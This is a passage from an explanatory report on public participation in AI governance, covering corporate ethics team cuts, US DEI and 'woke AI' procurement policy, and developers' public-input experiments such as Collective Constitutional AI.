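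The two accounts conflict on whether Gebru resigned, but Google doesn't dispute that managers told her to withdraw the paper. The managers may have thought the research was weak, but it passed a conference's peer review and was published in March 2021. Klein and D'Ignazio cite both women as examples of the "exclusion, even banishment" of people who speak out about AI's harms. Two cases can't show how often this happens, or whether profit was the motive. Google had, after all, hired Gebru when she was already known for Gender Shades, although that audit tested other companies' products.

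The dispute also showed that Google could control what outsiders learned about its research. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that managers had asked some researchers to adopt a more positive tone. The practitioners that Groves and colleagues interviewed also said companies had little reason to publish what they learned from participation. If a company keeps its findings secret, affected people may not know there is a decision to contest.

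### Why did companies close their ethics teams?

Companies began to cut ethics teams in late 2022. Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team in September. In November, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed most of a team that had audited its algorithms for bias and published the results.

Microsoft's cuts attracted the most attention because the company was then putting OpenAI's models into its products. According to the newsletter *Platformer*, Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The company laid off the rest in March 2023, during cuts of 10,000 jobs. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, an executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get the new models to customers quickly.

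Microsoft replied that it still had a central Office of Responsible AI and had put more specialists into its product teams. That May, it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Meta gave a similar account in November 2023 when it broke up its responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI group.

Embedding specialists in product teams may work well, because someone who sits with the engineers can raise a problem early. But that person reports to the manager whose launch they might delay. The number of specialists doesn't show whether anyone can overrule that manager, so both sides could be right about Microsoft.

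The closures also affect outside groups, because a community organisation can more easily approach a named team than 350 people scattered across a company, most of whom also do other jobs.

### The retreat from diversity programmes

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes mostly concern who works for a company, while participation concerns people outside it. The two are related because employees from marginalised groups often notice problems their colleagues miss, and the same managers tend to sponsor both.

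President Donald Trump's second administration made diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes legally and politically risky. In January 2025, Trump told agencies to end DEI programmes that the administration considered illegal, and to encourage private companies to do the same. Meta had ended most of its programmes earlier that month, citing legal and political changes. In February, Google dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups and pointed to its duties as a federal contractor.

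The pressure became more specific on 26 March 2026, when Trump signed an order on "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by federal contractors. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), contractors must pledge not to engage in such activities and must give agencies information on request. The National Law Review reports that the pledge became compulsory in new contracts on 24 April, and that agencies had until 24 July to add it to existing ones. A company that breaks the pledge can lose its contracts and face claims under a federal fraud law.

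Supporters of the policy consider many DEI programmes unfair to white people and men. Opponents say the programmes correct old inequalities, and that the order frightens companies out of legal activities. On 14 October 2026, a federal judge, Adam Abelson, declined to block the order. But *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that Abelson read the order as covering only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which was already illegal. The groups that had sued welcomed this reading. A separate case brought by 19 states continues.

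The government is also collecting less data. In July 2026, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law voted to end the annual reports in which large companies count their workers by race and gender (Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*). The agency had used the reports since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that they encourage companies to discriminate to improve their figures. Without the reports, outsiders will find it harder to produce a chart like the one that led to Christine Darden's promotion at NASA.

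The retreat from diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) has been uneven. Most of the largest US companies have changed their explicit board diversity requirements, according to Human Resources Director's *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules* (2026). But EHS Today's *Most Companies Still Committed to DEI* (2026) quotes a researcher at Catalyst, an organisation that promotes women at work, who says DEI is "evolving" and "not dying".

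Profit alone doesn't easily explain the retreat. A study from the University of California, Berkeley, compared large American companies in the S&P 500 before and after the January 2025 order. Companies that kept their programmes, such as Apple and Costco, did as well in revenue and share returns as those that cut them, such as Target and Walmart, according to the CBS News report *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them*.

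This finding weakens the claim that investors force companies to abandon social commitments. It also gives little support to the claim that diversity pays, since companies that kept their programmes did no better. Companies chose whether to cut their programmes, and those with the most to fear from the government may have cut first. A company could reasonably cut its programmes to protect a federal contract even if its shareholders didn't care.

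### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump applied the same politics to AI itself by signing *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier pays to remove the model.

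The order calls DEI one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex, but also building in concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality. The government thus named intersectionality, the central idea of both books, as a threat to reliable AI.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its wording is milder, repeating the ban on "ideological dogmas" but omitting the order's next words, "such as DEI". Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including a supplier's standing instructions to its model and the results of its bias tests.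 They had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules.

### Can a model be neutral?

Supporters of the order argue that public money should not pay for a tool that distorts the truth for a cause. Their best example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of Black Vikings and a female pope. Google stopped it from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. Supporters also point out that the order does not apply to private sales and lets suppliers comply by disclosing their choices.

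Another of the order's examples is a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. Somebody must have found this by changing the race in a request and comparing the answers, as researchers do when they test language models for bias. Supporters of neutrality therefore need some of the methods used by the people they criticise.

Critics reply that a neutral model is impossible. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the aim of unbiased AI but argues that bias is inherent in every system's data and design. A language model favours the views that appear most often in its training text, which may not be the most accurate. D'Ignazio and Klein would add that people decided what to record.

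The critics are right that developers can't avoid making choices. If a user asks for pictures of doctors, a model might show men and women in equal numbers, in the proportions found in the profession, or in those of its training images. No fact settles which is correct. But some choices are better than others. Historians know a good deal about tenth-century Vikings, and Gemini depicted them wrongly. Neutrality is a more reasonable standard for factual questions than for questions about how to represent people.

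Hickok also doubts that the government applies its principles evenly. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and other groups complained that Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, had repeated conspiracy theories about South Africa and the Holocaust. She writes that the administration kept expanding Grok's use. The campaign groups' complaint is not an independent test of Grok, and the government's rules can't provide one either, because they let suppliers evaluate themselves. Users' complaints also usually go to the supplier.

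Brookings, a think tank, is also concerned that the order could amount to an invitation to discriminate. The previous administration had warned that careless use of AI makes inequality worse, and Trump reversed this emphasis. The order does include discrimination by race or sex in what it opposes. Its practical effect will depend on which kinds of discrimination officials look for.

### What the order could mean for intersectional analysis

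Neither the order nor OMB's guidance bans a supplier from measuring how a model treats different groups. Suppose a supplier tests a chatbot for a benefits agency and finds that it gives wrong answers to 3% of questions overall, but to 12% when the person mentions being a disabled Black woman. Correcting those answers would make the chatbot more truthful, which the order requires.

The supplier would take a greater risk by secretly instructing the chatbot to discuss systemic racism whenever it explains a refused claim. An official could call that a hidden ideological judgement. Publishing the instruction would reduce the risk, because disclosure is acceptable under the order, but the agency might still not want to buy the product.

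In cases between these, suppliers will have to guess. Some will probably stop using the word "intersectional" and describe the work as testing accuracy for subgroups. This change of wording would not work for the fuller analysis that Kong and others want, because it is hard to study how racism and sexism shape a benefits system without mentioning them. A cautious supplier might report the error rates without explaining what causes them.

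The order covers only language models, so it does not apply to face-analysis programs like those in Gender Shades or scoring programs like COMPAS. OMB tells agencies to consider extending the requirements to some other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

By late 2026, different parts of the government were applying the order in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, spent much of the year on a standard contract clause. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to drafts, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency removed the ban on ideological judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers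 must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually.

The clause still lets the government test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and stop using a model at any time. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. This gives them a reason to keep measuring bias, though the government can decide what it tests for. Suppliers succeeded in softening the clause, which fits the argument that companies shape the rules they work under, even if civil rights groups might also prefer the softer version.

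The Pentagon has been firmer. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that tells buyers compliance is mandatory and gives them model contract wording, which they can adapt to each purchase.

These rules may not last. The GSA plans formal rule-making, and OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Henderson (2026), in *The Next Era of DEI*, expects them to investigate the administration's policies more than change the law. A later president could cancel the order, and suppliers who had rebuilt their products to comply would have to adjust again.

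### What have staff, unions, courts and journalists achieved?

Companies also face pressure to do more. Some of it has worked, usually when a company risked losing something it needed, such as skilled staff or finished scripts, or risked being sued.

| Pressure | What it achieved | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of Google employees opposed Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage (2018) | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons | Google dropped the promise in February 2025 |
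| About 20,000 Google employees walked out over sexual harassment (2018) | Google stopped forcing employees to settle disputes in private arbitration | It did not give employees a seat on the board |
| Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days (2023) | Studios may not make writers use AI, and must tell them when material they receive comes from AI | The agreement covers only the union's members |
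| Civil liberties groups sued Clearview AI, which collected billions of face photographs from the web (settled 2022) | Clearview may not sell access to its face database to most private US companies | Police in most states can still use it |
| *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military unit stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and employees protested (2025) | Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services | Microsoft dismissed several of the protesters |

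The Google cases show how much the effect of employee pressure depends on circumstances. In 2018 the company was competing for engineers and could not easily replace thousands of them. In April 2024, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 workers and kept the contract. Google said the workers had disrupted its offices, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had only watched.

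Google workers and contractors formed the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, a month after Gebru's departure. It accepts anyone who works for the company but has no general right to bargain on their behalf, so management can ignore its demands about products. The Hollywood writers' union had that right and used it to win rules that bind the studios. Klein and D'Ignazio point to such organising as a way to resist companies' control of AI. This organising comes closest to the Scandinavian unions' approach, but it protects people as workers. The tenants in the repair example don't work for the software company, so they can't put pressure on it by withholding their labour.

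Outsiders can change a company's practices when journalists and lawyers take up the same problem, as happened with Facebook's advertisements. In 2016, ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could hide housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian American users. Fair-housing groups sued, and in a 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode.

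This solved only part of the problem, because Facebook's own algorithm still chose which users saw an advertisement. The federal government sued over this too. In 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who could see a housing advertisement with those of the people who do see it, and then narrows the gap. An independent reviewer checked the results. The fair-housing groups had more power than most participants in AI projects, because Facebook needed their agreement to end their lawsuit. But they gained this power only after years of harm, and people looking for homes did not help design the system.

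In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about "disparate impact", in which a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone is shown to have intended it. Most of the harms that an intersectional audit finds are disparate impacts. States and private groups can still sue under many laws, but a company that discovers such a harm and does nothing now has less reason to fear federal action.

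## Can communities take part in shaping general-purpose models?

Communities have a realistic chance of shaping how a particular hospital or newspaper uses a general-purpose model, but they have had very little influence on the models themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked thousands of people how AI should behave. Each company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

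### Why is scale a problem of method?

The feminicide classifier had one purpose, so the researchers could find people who did that work and ask them what was wrong with the classifier. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that developers of general-purpose models don't know in advance what people will use them for. The same model might help a nurse write notes, a bank detect fraud and a pupil do homework. The affected community could include almost anyone, and no developer has the budget to list in advance all the ways the model could harm them.

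People also find it harder to draw on what they know when a model is general-purpose. One company practitioner, for example, recalled an unfocused public discussion of AI models. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it matters more for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could answer, but her experience would be far more useful for questions about a tutoring program for her own class.

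Cost is a more familiar obstacle. *Participatory AI*, written mostly by researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, notes that training the largest models can cost over a billion dollars and concludes that no community-based process can realistically overcome this barrier. A community that dislikes a model therefore can't credibly threaten to train its own.

Developers also replace models faster than most partnerships can build trust. In a public consultation that OpenAI published in August 2025, participants had judged some answers that predated a change in its safety training, so those answers no longer reflected how its latest models behaved. A community that has spent a year learning one model's faults may have to start again with the next. Written rules last longer than any one model, which may be one reason developers have mostly consulted the public about rules.

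In *Participation versus scale* (2024), Young, Ehsan and colleagues identify three differences between commercial AI and community-based methods. Companies develop AI centrally, while participatory projects spread the work among many groups. Companies sort the public into categories they can count, while communities define themselves. Companies tend to value public input because it improves a product, while people in the participatory tradition also value it for its own sake.

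Young and colleagues don't think these differences are permanent. Commercial AI reached its present scale because companies paid for the infrastructure to extend it from one setting to another, and the researchers argue that participation needs similar investment. There is some evidence that this could work. *Participatory AI* cites a project that built machine translation for over 30 African languages, with contributors who had no formal scientific training. The project shows that participation can involve many people, but because translation has a definite use, it doesn't show that participation can work for a model with no particular purpose.

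### The three-layer proposal

Suresh and colleagues reviewed how developers already involve outsiders, using the scale that Delgado and colleagues had applied to 80 smaller projects. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which workers compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give the kind the workers prefer. Developers also hold public votes on rules and invite outside experts to try to make a model misbehave (red teaming). Participants usually had no more than a consultative role in the decisions that mattered.

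Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. Companies have little incentive to share control, and a model meant for everyone has no local context for participants to be experts in. The second reason would still apply if a university, a government or an open-source group ran the model, so removing the profit motive would not by itself remove the limit.

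Suresh and colleagues propose a "subfloor" between the general-purpose model (the foundation) and its specific applications (the surface). This layer would consist of data, tests and rules that everyone working in one field can share. Charities, local governments or unions would own it, rather than the model's developer.

One of their examples is software that transcribes a medical appointment and drafts a summary for the patient's record. If the transcription model wrongly transcribes speech in a dialect or an accent, the error could end up in the record.

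| Layer | Who would take part | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation: the general-purpose model | The developer, with advice from outsiders | Outsiders could ask for changes but not require them |
| Subfloor: shared resources for clinical care | Patients' organisations, clinicians and specialists in health inequality | Which recordings to collect, which errors to test for, and what guidance to give hospitals |
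| Surface: one hospital's software | Local patients and staff | Whether to use the software at all, how patients can opt out, and what else to test |

An organisation in a mostly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language, and Black midwives might identify the errors most dangerous in maternity care. An organisation of Asian American immigrants might collect recordings of its members' accents and identify the errors most dangerous in mental health care. The groups would then pool their recordings and use them to fine-tune a shared model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each hospital could start from this model and add tests for its own patients.

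Pooling would also help with groups too small for any one clinic to measure. If 20 clinics each had recordings from 43 speakers of a dialect, together they could measure a 10% error rate to within about 2 percentage points, while each clinic alone could measure it only to within about 9.

The clinical example lets participants make decisions about how a model is used, but not about the model itself. The journalism example goes further, because writers and publishers could pool their copyright claims, perhaps through a union such as the NewsGuild, and refuse to let developers train on their work without payment. They would own something developers want, as Te Hiku Media does with its Māori recordings. Patients would have less bargaining power if a developer could get enough speech data elsewhere.

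All these examples are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues based them on existing uses of AI and discussed each with an expert. They also admit that the extra layer could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the software put a false diagnosis in a record, the developer, the patients' organisations and the hospital could blame one another. A subfloor that covered something as broad as the English language might become another central authority, and a company could support one mainly for publicity.

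The patients' organisations would also take on a lot of work. They would probably have to repeat their tests whenever the developer changed the foundation model, and some would have to find new funding to do so.

### Does participation work better on top of a model?

*Participatory AI* also concludes that participation has the most influence on systems that people build on top of general-purpose models. Participants in building these systems can contribute data about their own field and negotiate how a tool should fit into their work. Suresh and colleagues mainly propose new organisations, while *Participatory AI* focuses more on how designers and users should work together and leaves open who should govern the underlying model.

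In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia, who were designing a new interface with a language model. The first workshop explored what the editors thought of AI. For the second, the editors examined texts generated by a model, first alone and then together. The researchers used real examples because experienced editors often recognise a bad text before they can say what rule it breaks.

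The editors and researchers turned these judgements into an "editorial standard", a document setting out the conditions that generated text should meet. The editors are meant to keep revising it, so their influence could continue after the workshops. However, they were professionals whose judgement the encyclopedia already relied on, and the students and other readers who would use the interface did not help write the standard.

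Refusal is also easier at this level. The Danish encyclopedia Lex and Norway's Store Norske Leksikon have both banned the publication of AI-generated content, and neither needed a developer's permission. But a community that controls its own use of a model may still have no say in how other people's use affects it. Search engines, for example, increasingly answer questions with generated summaries, so readers may never reach the encyclopedias.

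### What have the developers tried?

The developers' own experiments try to give the public some influence over the model itself.

| Exercise | Participants | Their task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 adults in the United States | Propose and vote on rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a test model on the rules |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank possible answers to difficult requests | OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules and rejected or postponed others |
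| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discuss principles for chatbots | Meta published the results and treated them as advice |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Discuss how AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, should behave | As in 2023 |

#### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's experiment gave participants the most direct influence on a model. It used Constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. A second model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train the first model. Employees had written the existing constitution, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave the company an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

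*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing a language model's developer-written principles with principles drawn from public input. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and technically impossible statements, which left 275.

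The organisers then had to decide which statements had enough support. Polis had sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement got a score called group-aware consensus:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

P(agree | group A) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with the statement. Multiplying it by the same probability for the other group prevents a large group from outvoting a smaller one that strongly disagrees. The organisers wanted the new constitution to contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's (95), so they accepted statements that scored at least about 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed 85% approval in each.

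This rule protects groups that Polis identifies from participants' votes, but not necessarily groups whose members share a disadvantage. Suppose 10% of participants are disabled and spread evenly across the two groups. If every disabled participant and 80% of the others agree with a statement, it has 82% support in each group, so it scores 0.67 and fails.

The rule also excluded the most controversial principles. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so neither principle went into the constitution. Suresh and colleagues object that this left the company's developers in charge of deciding what counted. Still, choosing either principle would have imposed one group's view on the other.

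About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

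The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. Anthropic reported especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. The principle on disability may explain part of this. The emphasis on objectivity may also have made the model more likely to answer that it could not tell.

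But both models' answers were closer to the views of American liberals than to those of conservatives, by a similar margin. A politically varied group of participants did not produce a politically balanced model, probably because the constitution is only one of many influences on a model's answers. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. They trained both models with the same questions, and some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those questions.

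The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

#### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting "democratic inputs to AI". The teams tried online votes, group chats, interviews and other methods. Suresh and colleagues found that many such projects lacked clear guidance on how to use their results.

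OpenAI's later work is more closely connected to its products. The company publishes a Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time.

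This figure may overstate how much people agreed with the written rules. The ranking model was already trained on human preference data, so it may have ranked popular answers higher even where the Model Spec was unclear. Participants also never read the full document.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected it. The company postponed a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

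The company had a good reason to reject tailored political content, because somebody could use it to manipulate voters on a large scale. Participants had judged individual answers and not considered this danger. The voters who might receive such messages were most at risk, and a survey about what a chatbot should write for its user does not represent them well.

#### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums gave participants more time to think. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* explains that the 2023 forum used Deliberative Polling, which measures people's opinions before and after they discuss a subject. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the forum. The 2024 forum, described in *Community Forums*, moved to five countries outside Western Europe and North America.

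This makes Meta's programme the least centred on the United States. But Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the participants' feedback as something to "complement" what the company hears from experts and others, and Meta did not promise to follow it. The participants may well have been better informed than respondents to an ordinary poll, but they had no more power over Meta's decisions.

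### What has followed in 2026?

Anthropic has since asked many more people, but about less specific matters. In late 2025, it surveyed 51,993 Americans on their hopes and fears about AI and how they want companies and governments to manage it (Anthropic, 2026). It plans to repeat the survey regularly. It has also used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 Claude users around the world.

A survey this large can represent small groups much better than the 2023 experiment could. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about 520 people instead of 10, so the margin of error for an evenly divided opinion within that group would be about 4 percentage points instead of 31. The survey also had targets for race, which Huang and colleagues could not include because their survey company did not track it.

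However, respondents in the new survey could not write rules for a model. Only 15% of Americans in the survey trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trust independent experts. Asking more people for their opinions doesn't resolve this distrust while the company still makes the decisions.

OpenAI still describes collective alignment as one of its ways to get public feedback. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Members of the public can criticise the Model Spec but can't vote on it.

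### How do the experiments compare with what the two books ask for?

The companies and their partners set the main questions in all these exercises. Anthropic's participants had the most freedom because they could propose their own rules, but these had to be about how a chatbot behaves. For example, the organisers removed a proposal to restrict access to AI for people with criminal records. That proposal might have been unjust, but who should have access to AI is a reasonable subject for public debate. No exercise let participants decide whether the company should build a model, what data it should use or which customers it should serve.

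The companies mostly recruited individuals, whereas Costanza-Chock recommends working with community organisations, which can complain if a company ignores them. Anthropic also required participants to have read about or discussed generative AI. In its trials without this requirement, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. But the requirement excluded many people who had never heard of AI, even though it might affect them. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

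Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its announcement how much it had paid participants. Anthropic's raters, who compared the finished models, earned at least $15.50 an hour. Under the Design Justice Network's principles, the people who wrote the constitution might also have expected to share control of the result. Anthropic published the constitution and the anonymised data, so other researchers can use them. But they may find it hard to train a model on the constitution, since the researchers who did so doubted that they could have managed without close help from the method's inventors.

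Participants also could not stop a release or overrule the company. In Arnstein's terms, the exercises were consultation, although Anthropic's test came closer to shared decision-making because participants' votes largely determined the test model's constitution. They had this power only over the test model, and Anthropic alone decided which principle to add to its product.

### Is a representative sample fairer than priority for the most affected?

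Anthropic considered recruiting participants through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but chose a representative sample of Americans. Both books would give more weight to the people AI is most likely to harm.

Huang and colleagues defend their choice by citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that because people disagree about morality, developers should look for principles that many people consider fair, using a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. In the experiment, everyone could make proposals and each vote counted equally, so someone who lost a vote could still accept the result as fairly reached.

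This argument is especially strong for a general-purpose model. A tenants' association can reasonably lead a project about its members' homes, but a chatbot's rules apply to millions of people with no connection to any particular community organisation. If the company chose which groups to prioritise, it could choose those most likely to agree with it. Members of Black in AI work in or study AI, so they may have little in common with a Black patient whose doctor uses transcription software.

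Meg Young, who co-wrote *Participation versus scale*, argues the opposite in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* (2025). She says a representative sample can dilute the concerns of those with the most to lose by mixing them with the opinions of people who have little at stake. Those closest to a harm can also suggest more specific changes, which may protect everyone. She does not claim that the most affected people represent the whole public.

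*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles also govern the model's answers to people who voted against them. The consensus score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Equal votes also don't reflect how much a decision matters to each voter. For most people, a rule about how a model should describe disabled people has few consequences, but for some it may affect whether an employer or a doctor takes them seriously.

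The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Young traces representative samples to deliberative democracy, a tradition in political philosophy about how to make legitimate decisions on behalf of a whole public. Community-based research focuses more on shifting power to the people a decision affects most. A sample of 1,000 people is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot should give its opinion on politics, but it may include few or no speakers of a rare dialect, so it is a poor way to find out how transcription software fails them.

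Giving priority to the most affected people is harder when a model has many uses, because each use affects different people most. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) note that identifying and reaching all the relevant groups is still a practical challenge for participatory AI projects. This is another reason to divide the work as Suresh and colleagues suggest. A representative sample could help set the general rules for the foundation model, and affected communities could lead where a particular use puts them at risk.

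Some harms start in the foundation model, so affected communities would also need a way to challenge the general rules. A developer could combine the two methods by building on Anthropic's experiment, in which a representative sample supported a principle about disabled people. Disability organisations could have revised the principle's wording before training and tested the model afterwards. The developer could agree in advance not to release the model until it had corrected any harmful answers they found. None of the three companies made such a commitment to the people it consulted.

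## Which procedures and rules have been tried, and did they change decisions?

Companies and public agencies have tried to make consultation routine with checklists, expert panels, discussion guides and impact assessments. There is little evidence that these measures have changed what anyone builds. In the best-documented case, Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a model for checking benefit applications, tested it even though they advised against it, and dropped it 20 months later because officials could not show that it was fair.

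### Checklists, panels and guidebooks

A checklist is a simple way to get a busy team to ask about fairness. Michael Madaio and three colleagues at Microsoft Research designed one with 48 practitioners, and described the process in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Their checklist covers a product from the first idea to maintenance after release, and prompts the team to look for possible harms and ask for outside views. The researchers concluded that such a checklist could formalise fairness work that had depended on individuals who happened to care, and give those individuals some backing.

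The study asked practitioners what they wanted from a checklist, so it can't show whether teams that use one build different products. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers recognised that a procedure alone cannot overcome conflicts between values. In the repair example, a checklist would remind the software company to ask which tenants its tool might harm, but the product manager could write down the answer and keep the launch date. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics tools, recommends that such tools also help staff ask their managers for time and money and talk to people without technical training.

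In 2019, Google started the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a series of regular meetings with outside experts from universities and non-profit organisations who study inequality in fields such as education, law and criminal justice. As Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*, a product team presents a tool and its known failures, and the experts discuss whom it could harm and how to prevent this. Google pays the experts for their time. Afterwards, the organisers may give the team a summary or help it develop test examples designed to expose faults.

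Some teams wanted the experts to approve methods of estimating users' demographic traits so that they could compare results between groups. The experts replied that the deeper problem was whether people trusted a large technology company with such data, which engineers who only wanted to fill a gap in their figures might not have considered.

The roundtable has no veto and no formal place in Google's approval process, although that process sometimes sends teams to it. Smith-Loud and colleagues list changes that teams may make afterwards, such as collecting more varied data or avoiding a harmful use. But the sessions they describe mostly changed how teams thought about a problem, and they trace none of them to a change in a particular product. Smith-Loud and colleagues also run the roundtable or sit on it, so they have reasons to judge it favourably. Google's researchers, rather than the groups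 at risk, chose the members.

Most tools for responsible AI are meant for use after somebody has decided to build a system. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, wanted to help American public agencies decide whether to build one at all. They give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud-detection system for over two years before it realised that more than 90% of the accusations were false.

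Kawakami and colleagues developed the guidebook with 11 community advocates and 21 people who had worked in public services or studied for such work. It contains 132 questions: 52 about the tool's goals, 38 about society and the law, 18 about data and 24 about how the agency will manage the tool. The questions include what evidence there is that the problem exists and what new problems the tool would create if it worked perfectly. Staff discuss a selection of questions at a workshop, then write a report with their recommendation and the main arguments against it. The agency is supposed to publish the report and invite comments.

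One participant's managers had asked for a model to help with decisions about fraud investigations. The participant's team tried to "get them away from this" because the model would have produced many false alarms and investigations are very intrusive. With the guidebook, the team could have raised these points before anyone became attached to the idea.

The first version of the guidebook is for discussions among agency staff, although several participants wanted to include community members. One advocate warned that agencies put off consulting people, so that "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". The four agencies planned to try the guidebook, but Kawakami and colleagues could not report in their 2024 paper whether it changed any decisions. On the project's website, they describe version 1 as a work in progress.

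Newer handbooks give more practical advice on involving the public. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives agency staff arguments for persuading their leaders, such as that early feedback can save money later. A toolkit from the research institute Data & Society (2026) fits consultation to each phase of a project, including when an agency first asks suppliers for information. These suggestions are sensible, but consultation is still optional if staff have to persuade their leaders to allow it.

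### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds nothing wrong. In 2019 it began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first check. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

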